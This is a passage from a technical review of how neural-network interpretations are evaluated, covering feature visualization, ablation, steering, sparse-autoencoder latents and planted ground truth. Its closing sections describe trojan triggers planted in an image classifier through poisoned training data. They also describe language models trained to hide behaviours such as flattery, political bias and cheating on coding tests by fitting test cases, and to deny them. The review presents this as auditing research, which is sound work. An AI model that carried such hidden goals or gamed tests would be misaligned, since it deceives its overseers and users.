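The result is most surprising for linear units, because they only add up pixels with fixed weights. In a picture of two pixels, one unit might respond only to how bright the left pixel is, and another only to how dark the right pixel is. A picture with a bright left pixel and a dark right one activates both units as strongly as possible, and the reverse picture activates both as little as possible. But if both pixels are bright, the first unit is at its maximum and the second at its minimum.

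In practice, a viewer could probably tell these two units apart. Optimization that starts from random noise would leave a pixel the unit ignores at its random starting value, so that pixel would look different in each run. Geirhos and colleagues also mention that regularization, a penalty on certain kinds of picture, could make linear units predictable.

Top-activating photographs have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their ten highest points and still behave very differently, even quite close to those points. The theory therefore also applies to most of the grids in rating studies. The theory concerns a single fixed set of pictures, so it is separate from the finding that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset.

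### Comparing pictures layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated patterns, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. Most networks have not been tampered with, so the team looked for a similar gap between visualizations and photographs in an ordinary InceptionV1.

The study used units in the last layer, where each unit is known to represent one ImageNet category. If a visualization for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers picked ten categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. Comparing all 1,000 categories in full would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

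For every layer, they calculated how similarly two pictures activate its units, using a rank correlation. They then placed the visualizations on a scale:

score = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

Here S_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same category, S_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and S_diff is that between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means a visualization of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

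The score was around 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The visualizations do activate the right unit, but mostly through a different path in the network than photographs do.

The gap might exist because the visualizations are unlike anything in the training data. To test this, the researchers compared photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Photographs of the same kind of object still activated units more similarly than visualizations and photographs did, except in the last few layers. So unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the gap, although visualizations may be far stranger to the network than any unfamiliar photograph.

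Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Ten categories and one network are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, especially since researchers mostly want visualizations for units in the middle of a network, whose meaning they don't know. Photographs of cats may also resemble one another partly because they share backgrounds such as sofas and carpets, which a good visualization of "cat" should leave out. Still, the middle layers are supposed to represent things like paws and ears, and it is hard to see why a good picture of a cat would score near 0 there.

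Passing the check would not prove much either. If a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture would pass, but viewers would think the unit responds to cows.

### Why people can still predict correctly

A guarantee has to hold for every function in a family, but a researcher only needs the picture to be informative about one unit. Most trained units may be of a kind that people interpret correctly. In two-choice experiments, people predict activations from feature visualizations better than chance.

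Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between the theorem and the experiments. A person's way of reading pictures is a decoder, and it may happen to work for a unit f. The theorem implies only that there is another unit f′, with the same visualization, about which the same person would be wrong. The person can't tell from the picture which unit it shows. The experiments were also easier than the task in the theorem, because the query images came from the extremes of each unit's range.

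It is not known whether training on photographs tends to produce units like f, and they think answering this would require solving some very large problems in learning theory. They stress that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but this doesn't show how often networks learn them.

The experiments with people give a reason to trust visualizations somewhat more than the theorem alone would justify. The units were mostly a random sample, and people beat chance on average, so units that match how people read the pictures must be more common than units that mislead them, at least for extreme photographs. But this support comes from checking many predictions against the network, and a convincing picture of a new unit adds nothing to it. People may also have got some answers right by sorting by object category, a shortcut that *Capability ≠ Interpretability*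 (2026) also describes.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units with existing human test results, they started the optimization from photographs that strongly activated the unit and measured how sharply the optimization path turned from one step to the next. Units whose paths started out straighter were easier for people to predict (r = −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship weakened when they included the whole path, and a second measure of straightness showed no relationship (r = 0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

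### More natural-looking pictures

Newer methods are designed to avoid the strange patterns that come from pushing an activation as high as possible. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of about 50 real images. For a unit inside the network, the real images are crops that activate it strongly, and the method gives more weight to whatever contributed to the unit's activation.

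*VITAL* tested its pictures on networks and on people separately. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of *VITAL*'s pictures to the intended category, compared with 29% for MACO, an earlier method. CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, recognized 67% of *VITAL*'s, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In the main user study, 58 people rated how well pictures fitted a word and how well they fitted a unit's top-activating crops, and described pictures in their own words. *VITAL* did best on all three tasks.

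These tests provide weaker evidence about units inside the network than about categories. People wrote free descriptions only for categories, where the right answer is known. For inner units, they compared the pictures with top-activating crops. *VITAL* imitates this kind of image, so a high rating partly confirms that the imitation worked. A second study with 42 people also favored *VITAL*, but by a smaller margin. On nine inner units, 95% of answers were correct with *VITAL* and 89% with MACO.

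The supplement to *VITAL* also measures how strongly the pictures activate 90 inner units. A *VITAL* picture activated the unit more strongly than a top-activating photograph about 56% of the time, and a MACO picture did so only 26% of the time. The MACO result is odd, because MACO explicitly maximizes activation, and Geirhos and colleagues report that such visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The comparison may have used weaker MACO pictures than the method can produce.

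Making a picture look better can also make it fit the network less well. When Görgün and colleagues weighted their picture of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, by what mattered to ResNet50's decision, only the cap and the colour of its spore print remained. Without the weighting, the picture showed a whole mushroom, which people recognize more easily. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness, and their standard method leaves out the weighting for categories.

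*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a statistical objection to showing the single strongest picture. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody will ever see it. In the same way, the best-scoring picture can be completely unlike the pictures that normally activate a unit. The paper's method therefore draws samples from

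q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is how common a picture is among natural images, s(x) is its activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. If viewers knew p and all of q, they could work out every activation up to a constant, which a maximum never allows. They actually see four samples from the upper end.

This study does better than *VITAL* at separating how a picture looks from how strongly it activates a latent. The researchers tuned the three methods to reach similar activations, and blinded raters still preferred the new method's pictures. Those pictures scored 2.92 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers an image generator with text prompts. The researchers didn't test whether the raters' descriptions predicted activations on other images.

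*DEXTER* (2025) also steers an image generator through a text prompt, which makes realistic pictures but can favour things that are easy to put into words. *A Distributional View* shows how misleading such steering can be. The researchers kept a latent's activation between about 16 and 18 while pushing the picture increasingly hard towards a fixed text. The pictures changed completely, so a viewer would have named the latent differently each time.

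*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the unit, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in an earlier layer. Its pictures pass the layer-by-layer check, and on average they resemble photographs of their category more than those photographs resemble one another. The penalty encourages this resemblance, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be without the penalty. The paper also shows that a natural-looking picture can mislead. Exaggerating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces bus-like details, even though the iguana suppresses the school bus unit. The remedy is to hide the parts of the picture that did not contribute to the activation.

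In its human experiment, people chose which of two similar images strongly activated a unit. They were right 58.4% of the time with the exaggerated pictures, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports the improvement as significant (p = 0.021), but that is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about five points on each figure. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the covered-picture task with 174 people and found that accuracy depended significantly on which visualizations they saw. But those units were in the output layer, where the units' names are already known.

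## Experiments that change the network's insides

Ratings, prediction tasks and feature visualizations all concern how the input activates a unit. Even if a visualization shows exactly what activates a dog unit, the classifier may not use that unit. To find out how the rest of the network uses the activation, researchers have to change it and observe the effect on the output.

### Ablation, steering and edited inputs

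The simplest change is ablation. A researcher runs the network on some test inputs, runs it again with the unit held at a fixed value (usually zero), and calculates

importance = score before ablation − score after ablation

The score is often accuracy. If a classifier gets 80% of photographs right with the dog unit and 79.9% without it, the unit's importance is 0.1 percentage points. A positive number shows that the network uses the unit, but if the name "dogs" is right, removing the unit should lower accuracy on photographs of dogs and hardly change it on photographs of teapots.

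Steering raises the activation instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the usual formula for an SAE latent:

x′ = x + α m v

Here x is the layer's list of activations, v is the direction that the latent adds to it, m is a typical size for the latent (such as its highest activation), and α sets the strength. If the latent stands for cake, the language model should start writing about cake.

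Researchers can also edit the input instead of the network, for example by painting out the dog, to see whether the unit's activation falls.

| What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | Which claim this tests |
|---|---|---|
| One thing in the input | The unit's activation | Effect of changing the input |
| The unit's activation, down to zero (ablation) | The network's output | Effect on the output: does the network need the unit? |
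| The unit's activation, upwards (steering) | The network's output | Effect on the output: can the unit produce the effect? |

Ablation and steering can give different results. If another unit carries the same information as the dog unit, switching the dog unit off may change nothing, even though turning it up makes the classifier label all kinds of images as dogs.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

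Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units with an obvious preference matter more than others. For every unit in an image classifier they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite category and μ_rest is its average over all the other categories. A unit that is active for only one category scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every category scores 0. They then ablated each unit and measured how much worse the network did.

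In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by ablation was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating the others.

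The pooled correlation between selectivity and ablation damage could be negative even if selectivity made no difference within any layer, because selectivity rose from the early layers to the later ones while ablation did more damage in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues therefore also looked at each layer separately. The early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the image that most activates a unit, may be misleading.

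*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but finds that the loss is often concentrated in a few categories. Ablating a unit that responds to beds, for example, badly harmed recognition of bed-related categories. If accuracy drops by 30 percentage points on one of 1,000 equally common categories, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. For a unit with a specific name, the drop on the relevant categories is therefore a better test than the drop in overall accuracy.

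Selectivity is also a poor stand-in for coherence. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, and grass is equally common behind the deer, dogs, frogs and horses of CIFAR-10 and absent from the other six categories. The unit's selectivity would be 0.5, but people who saw its top photographs might rate its coherence 5. Morcos and colleagues say that they measured selectivity for categories, not features, and that their result may not hold for features.

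Ablation can show what a finished network relies on, but not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos penalized networks for becoming selective during training in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need class selectivity and that in some cases learning it makes them worse. The paper calls the study of selectivity in single neurons a possible "red herring" for anyone trying to understand how a network works.

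That is fair for selectivity, but it doesn't settle whether a selective unit matters in a network that has one. A company that had trained all its staff to do accounts might do just as well without an accounts department, but closing the department in a company that has one would still cause trouble.

Colin and colleagues made a more direct comparison by measuring both how well people could predict a unit and how much the unit mattered. They estimated importance without switching anything off, by multiplying a unit's activation by the rate at which the network's score for a category changes with that activation. This product would equal the effect of ablating the unit if the score changed linearly with the activation, but in a real network it is an approximation.

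The directions, which people predicted better than neurons, were slightly more important than the matching neurons in VGG16 (p = 0.001). In ResNet50 there was no significant difference in importance (p = 0.36), although people's advantage with directions was larger there (8.9 percentage points, against 4.4 in VGG16, when the references were matched by category). The units that were easier to predict therefore mattered at least about as much as the harder ones, but there is little sign that more coherent units are more important.

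### Clusters of neurons

A network might compute with groups of neurons, in which case we would learn little from the importance of single neurons. Hod and colleagues tested groups found by an algorithm, measuring coherence and importance separately.

They first turned the network into a graph with a node for every neuron (or every channel, in a convolutional network). The strength of a link is either the absolute value of the weight between two neurons or the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. Both measures ignore the sign, so a neuron that suppresses another counts as closely linked to it.

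The algorithm, spectral clustering, then looks for a division of the graph that keeps the following sum small:

Σ (strength of the links leaving a cluster / strength of all the links of its neurons)

Checking every possible division would take too long, so the algorithm finds an approximate answer from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. Hod and colleagues divided small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet networks into 32. They clustered the whole network at once or one layer at a time, with either kind of link, which gives four sets of clusters per network. If a cluster spanned several layers, they studied its neurons in each layer separately.

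They measured a cluster's importance by removing the whole cluster (ablation) and recording the drop in accuracy on test images. They used three measures of coherence. The first is the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across categories. A large difference would suggest that the network uses the cluster for particular categories. For the other two, they optimized an image to activate the entire cluster. The visualization score is the total activation the image produces, which should be high if the neurons respond to related things. The last measure is the entropy of the network's output for the image, which is low if the network confidently assigns the image to one category.

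These numbers are hard to interpret alone because removing more neurons usually does more damage, and the damage also depends on the layer. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If the clustering were no better than random grouping, the real cluster would rank first among the 20 about 5% of the time.

They combined the rankings in a Fisher statistic. If pᵢ is a cluster's position among the 20 as a fraction, close to 0 for the best, the statistic for n clusters is

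−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

If the rankings were random, the statistic would be about 0.98. The logarithm gives heavy weight to first places. A cluster that ranks first contributes 3.69, and one that ranks last contributes 0.03. If half of the clusters ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86, far above chance, even though the clusters would do no better than random groups on average. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an average effect, which compares each cluster's value with the mean of its random groups.

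The table counts, out of 20 combinations of network and clustering method, how often the average effect favoured the real clusters.

| Measure | Property | Combinations that favour real clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | Importance | 7 |
| Range of drops across categories | Coherence by category | 0 |
| Visualization score | Coherence by input feature | 16 |
| Entropy of the output | Coherence by category | 9 |

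For the drop in accuracy, the Fisher statistic was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations and reached 2.54. The algorithm therefore finds more clusters of high importance than chance would, but in most networks the typical cluster is less important than a random group. In one set of clusters from a CIFAR-10 network, the Fisher statistic was 1.50, but the average effect corresponds to about half the damage of random groups.

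The visualization scores are the best evidence for coherence. On the two ImageNet networks tested this way, VGG-16 and VGG-19, a single optimized image activated real clusters roughly 9% to 22% more strongly than random groups. Part of this difference is expected when the links between neurons come from activations, since neurons that respond together on photographs should also respond together to an optimized image. But clusters found from the weights alone, without using any images, did about as well on those two networks. However, the score adds up the absolute sizes of the activations before the network sets negative ones to zero, so an image that strongly suppresses half of the cluster would also score well.

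Removing a real cluster also spread the damage more evenly across categories than removing random neurons did. Where clusters were less important than random groups, this may only reflect smaller drops overall. But in VGG-16, the clusters were more important and the range of drops across categories was still narrower. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters deal with features of the input rather than particular categories. For example, removing a cluster for wheels would make the network worse at classifying cars, buses and bicycles.

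Hod and colleagues used no lay raters; they wanted a method that works without people. They admit that their two properties may not correspond to anything a person could understand. The method doesn't show what a cluster does, so they recommend it for choosing which clusters to examine more closely.

Raters could test that recommendation by viewing optimized images for real clusters and random groups, shuffled together without labels, and rating how clear each theme is before naming it. This would show whether the clusters with high visualization scores are the ones people find coherent, and whether people name them alike. Correlating the ratings with the drops in accuracy would then show whether clusters that look clear also tend to be important. The most demanding version would ask people which of two categories loses more accuracy when the cluster is removed. Their answers could be checked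 against the network, and the question bears directly on the fifth claim.

### Interpretable latents and useful latents

Steering gives researchers a practical reason to care about SAE latents, because a latent with a clear meaning ought to be a good control knob. Wang and colleagues checked this with 90 SAEs, which they trained on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A machine rater scored how well descriptions of an SAE's latents predicted activation on new texts. To measure usefulness, the researchers steered with 100 latents per SAE while the model followed ordinary instructions, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appeared (C), whether the text followed the instruction (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

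3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the grades is zero. A text full of cake that ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. This means that if you pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, which is not reliable enough to choose an SAE on interpretability alone. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and disappeared among those with several hundred.

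Steering mostly failed. Average scores were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly all scores are close to zero. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next word, which raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40. An SAE's interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.069) with how much this selection improved its steering score.

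They read this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best. That doesn't quite follow, because the gain is a percentage improvement over the SAE's own starting score, and an SAE that steered well from the start had less room to improve. A correlation with the final scores would have tested the claim more directly.

The link might be weak because machine raters judge a latent by what activates it, whereas steering depends on what the latent adds to the layer, and the two can differ. Liu and colleagues separately described what activates and what is promoted by each of 215 latents. The two descriptions had the same meaning in 29.3% of cases, such as a latent that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the meanings were different but related, as with a latent that responds to "alone" and promotes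 "horrible" and "cruel". The remaining 7% had no visible connection, as with a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

These shares are approximate, because Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs by their own judgment with help from a language model. Not every difference should count against the fifth claim, either. If a latent for tourism makes the model more likely to write "Malibu", the effect fits its name well enough. The latent for "alone" is more worrying, since hardly anyone would guess from its top texts that it makes the model's output gloomier. Information about the output end also helps with steering. When Liu and colleagues used their descriptions of both ends to choose latents, steering performance was 23% better than without selection.

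In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret a latent from the weights rather than from example texts. The table at the end of a language model turns its last layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying a latent's direction by this table shows which words the latent promotes. Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top ten words are variants of one idea, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust", and the scores concentrate on a few words.

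In two sizes of the model Gemma-2, about a quarter of the latents qualified. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, so the pattern across layers is more interesting. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early latents promoted a coherent set of words, but over half did in the final layer. Early latents instead tended to respond to particular input words, as shown by comparing the table of input words with the weights that activate each latent. Researchers can therefore have a good name for what an early latent detects without having a comparable one for its effect.

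To check the method, they ablated 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of the word that the weights associated with that latent. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic latent of matching size that was active at the same place in the text. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison latents.

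This experiment clearly shows that the named word depends on the latent. The result is less surprising than it looks, especially in late layers, because a latent that points towards the word "trust" will raise the score of "trust" almost by arithmetic, unless a later layer interferes. Since each latent was at its strongest, the experiment doesn't show how much the latent contributes to ordinary text.

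### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

For the fourth claim, researchers need to change one thing in the input and nothing else. Covering part of a photograph with a square is imprecise, because the square may hide half a dog and some lawn. In the occlusion experiment, people predicted the result only slightly better with reference images than without. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make cleaner edits. In one collection, a bird keeps its pose and background while one feature changes, such as its belly going from plain to striped. In another, an object such as an umbrella is removed from a street scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

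They first matched latents to attributes using ordinary photographs that people had already labelled. For each attribute they picked up to three latents whose activity agreed best with the labels, measured by F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They allowed several latents because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Then they ran the edited pairs through the network and calculated

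score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the change in how often at least one latent for the added attribute is active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose that painting on stripes makes the "striped" latents active in 60% of pictures instead of 20%, and the "plain" latents active in 40% instead of 70%. The score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

The score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's pictures are, hardly distinguished these from trained SAEs. This is a serious weakness, because raters also see that similarity when they look at a grid of the top pictures.

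SAEs that matched the labels well didn't always respond well to the edits. With the TopK design, larger SAEs matched the labels of the bird photographs better but responded worse to the edits. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated for birds, but for everyday objects the correlation was around zero or negative. A larger SAE has more latents, so it is easier to find one that correlates with an attribute without responding to it. For instance, a latent for water would match "webbed feet" quite well but wouldn't respond to an edit of the feet.

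So a name can fit new photographs from the same source, as the third claim requires, and still fail the fourth. The image generator used for the edits may also leave faint traces that the network detects and people don't. Klotz and colleagues found that latents for attributes they hadn't edited stayed stable, which makes it less likely that the network was responding to such traces. They used existing labels, so they didn't test whether people looking at the latents would choose the same names. They also didn't measure what the network does with the latents afterwards.

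### How interventions mislead

An intervention can do damage because it puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. If a unit's activation is always between 5 and 6, setting it to 0 may disrupt every later layer, whatever the unit represents. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels in their CIFAR-10 networks to their average activation was more harmful than setting them to zero. Many units in such networks are often at exactly zero and rarely at their average. For example, a unit that is at 0 for nine images in ten and at 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

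The usual remedies are to try several replacement values, including the unit's real activation on some other input, and to make a change of the same size to a comparison unit, as Liu and Deng did. For steering, researchers should report results at several strengths and check that the output still makes sense. Wang and colleagues reported six strengths and graded the output for fluency.

SAEs add a complication, because they never rebuild a layer perfectly. If a researcher swaps the layer's activations for the SAE's version with one latent switched off, the output changes partly because of the rebuilding error. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid this by keeping the original activations h and adding only the change due to the latent:

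h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where z is the latent's activation, w is its direction and γ is the factor by which they scale it. With γ = 1 nothing changes, and with γ = 0 the latent's contribution is gone.

Backup mechanisms cause the opposite problem, where ablation finds no effect even though the unit matters. If two units both detect dogs and a later layer needs only one of them, removing either unit alone doesn't lower accuracy, so each has an importance of zero. But removing both might lower accuracy on dogs by 30 percentage points. *Selectivity considered harmful* warns that such redundancy can make ablation of single neurons misleading, and describes a study in which selective units looked unimportant when researchers removed them one at a time but beneficial when they removed many together.

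When several units do the same job, removing one may have little effect, so the standard remedy is to remove units in growing numbers. The order matters because, if two units both detect dogs, the second may seem unimportant until the first is gone. Morcos and colleagues averaged over ten random orders. Removing a whole cluster, as Hod and colleagues did, also helps if the copies are in the same cluster. Finding no effect from removing a single unit is weak evidence that the unit is unimportant, and steering the same unit is an easy second check.

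The hardest problem is that several names can fit the same real effect. If ablating a unit makes a classifier worse at recognizing dogs, the unit might represent dogs, fur, or the lawns dogs often stand on. Researchers can narrow the options by recording in advance what each name predicts. If the unit represents fur, ablating it should also impair recognition of bears, whereas if it represents lawns, the classifier should also have trouble with other things found on grass, such as croquet balls. Editing the inputs also helps separate these possibilities.

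Gu and colleagues had this difficulty with photographs of birds. Two latents can be active on almost the same patches of the same pictures, even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. They changed each latent's strength and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. Changing one latent makes the pattern fade, and changing the other makes it denser.

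To test whether these pictures help, they had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two new photographs activates a latent more. For one network on a collection of North American birds, accuracy was 66.3% with top-activating examples alone and 68.2% with the altered pictures added. Adding examples with low activations instead raised accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the altered pictures to the top-activating examples lowered the same network's accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. The altered pictures thus seem most useful when the differences between the alternatives are subtle.

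## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Several names can fit the same unit because nobody knows beforehand what the network learned in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to follow a rule they chose. They then give people or tools an interpretation of the network and count how often those people or tools recover the rule.

Planting a known rule in a network directly tests whether an interpretation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that nobody has a set of correct interpretations to test against. When researchers plant a rule, they know one part of how the network works, so they can tell when an interpretation of that part is wrong, however convincing it sounds. But a planted rule may be easier to find than anything a network learns by itself.

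### Triggers planted in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. The researchers added triggers to a small share of the training photographs (one in 3,000 for most triggers), gave these photographs false labels, and trained the network a little longer. There were three kinds of trigger:

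- **Patches.** A smiley pasted anywhere into a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** Repainting the whole photograph with the texture of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream".
- **Ordinary objects.** A fork that happened to be in the photograph made it answer "cicada".

The team then used nine methods to generate pictures that push the network towards the wrong answer. Some of the methods were forms of feature visualization, and others came from research on fooling classifiers. If a method is faithful, its pictures for "cicada" should contain something like a fork. For each method, 100 participants saw ten pictures per trojan and chose which of eight possible triggers the pictures resembled. Another 100 participants saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

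No single method got people above 50% on average. Two well-known forms of feature visualization showed no convincing success, and no method helped much with the style triggers. The combined pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

For two of the methods, Casper and colleagues also visualized individual inner neurons, choosing the ten that most increased the network's score for the wrong answer. People did worse with these pictures than with pictures of the output neuron itself, even though a rater might well have found some of the inner-neuron pictures coherent. The researchers think this is because several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and because many of the neurons they visualized had little to do with it.

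They also tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs that contained the patch. Most did not reliably mark the patch better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, consistently did better.

The task was easier than real debugging because the researchers knew which wrong answer to investigate and the survey listed the trigger among eight options. Planted links also tend to be unusually strong. The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of photographs, but the ordinary objects worked on only 31% to 43%. A method that passes this test may still miss a fault nobody planted, though failing it is a bad sign.

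### How many correct answers beat guessing

Someone who guesses among eight options is right 12.5% of the time. If 100 people all guess, the number of correct answers will vary around 12.5, with a standard error of

√(0.125 × 0.875 × 100) ≈ 3.3

Guessing would produce 19 or more correct answers about 4% of the time and 18 or more about 7% of the time, so 19 is the lowest score that counts as better than guessing by the usual 5% standard. A method would need a true accuracy of about 22% to have an 80% chance of scoring at least 19. That is a low requirement, because at 22% accuracy only about one person in nine has recognized the trigger and the rest are guessing.

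The more questions there are, the higher a score must be to count as better than chance. With twelve trojans, there is a 39% chance that at least one score reaches 19 by luck alone, if the scores are independent. A standard correction raises the threshold to 23 correct answers for twelve questions, and to 26 for all 120 results from the ten surveys.

Even a score of 30 might not show that the pictures helped, because people who don't know the answer rarely choose evenly. Suppose the right answer is the strawberry, and 30% of people would pick it without seeing any pictures because it is the most eye-catching option. Then 30 correct answers out of 100 would be far above the 12.5% expected from even guessing, but would be no evidence for the method. The fair comparison is with a second group of 100 people who see the options but no pictures. If 30 of them are right, the group with pictures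 needs about 42 correct answers to provide evidence that the pictures helped.

Casper and colleagues describe a related problem that this second group would not reveal. Pictures from one method, TABOR, looked essentially like random noise, but the noise may have resembled the right option slightly more than the wrong ones. A third group could test for this by viewing pictures that the same method made for a network without the trojan. If they choose the right option just as often, the resemblance has nothing to do with the planted rule.

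### Networks that run a known program

A trojan is one known rule in a network that is otherwise unknown. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) went further in *Tracr* and built networks in which every step is known. Their compiler sets the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, by translating a short human-readable program instead of by training.

One of their programs calculates what share of the letters so far are x. For the text "xacx", it works in two steps:

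1. Mark each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiled network represents each letter with 14 numbers. The first twelve describe the input, the thirteenth holds the mark from the first step, and the fourteenth holds the average. A researcher therefore knows that the thirteenth number means "this is an x", that the output depends on it, and whether each of the five claims is true of this unit.

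But a compiled network is a poor substitute for a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and it stores each variable separately, whereas trained networks often mix several features in the same neurons. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to follow known programs while keeping their weights more like those of ordinary networks.

Gupta and colleagues run a network on one text but replace the activations of one component with those it has on another text. If that component is supposed to hold the mark for x, the replacement should change the network's output exactly as swapping the marks would change the program's output. They train the network to match the program in this way. An earlier version of the method swapped only the components that had a role in the program, so the others could carry out part of the computation undetected.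 Gupta and colleagues also swap those other components and penalize any change in the output.

They used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic methods for finding the components that carry out a task. One method, ACDC, clearly beat a rival (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests on networks without a known answer had not made clear which was better. The main benefit of a known answer is that researchers can settle which of two tools is more accurate.

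The networks are less useful for testing what people see in a unit. Each performs a single simple task, so it has too few features to mix them as large networks do. Nearly any rater would recognize a unit for the letter x, but that would be little evidence about units for dogs or legal language. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations, and three missed most of the true directions. Those activations have the opposite limitation, because they contain many features but no program that uses them.

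### Hidden behaviours in language models

Newer studies plant behaviours in full-sized language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from admitting to it. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

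Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. A team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator questions the model, uses one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any guess is right.

Ten guesses allow for some lucky hits, so the tools need to be compared with an investigator that can only chat, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had the model continue a wide range of raw texts, which raised success to 58.0%. SAEs and another tool that reads activations gave little benefit on any type of model. A tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have.

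SAEs did help in individual cases. In a model given one type of training, the chatting investigator found hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when it had SAE latents about regulation and criticism of government to follow up, but in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools.

In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The SAE latents had clear names and included some for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which relate directly to this behaviour. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An investigator can therefore have a good name for what activates a latent and still fail to identify the model's behaviour.

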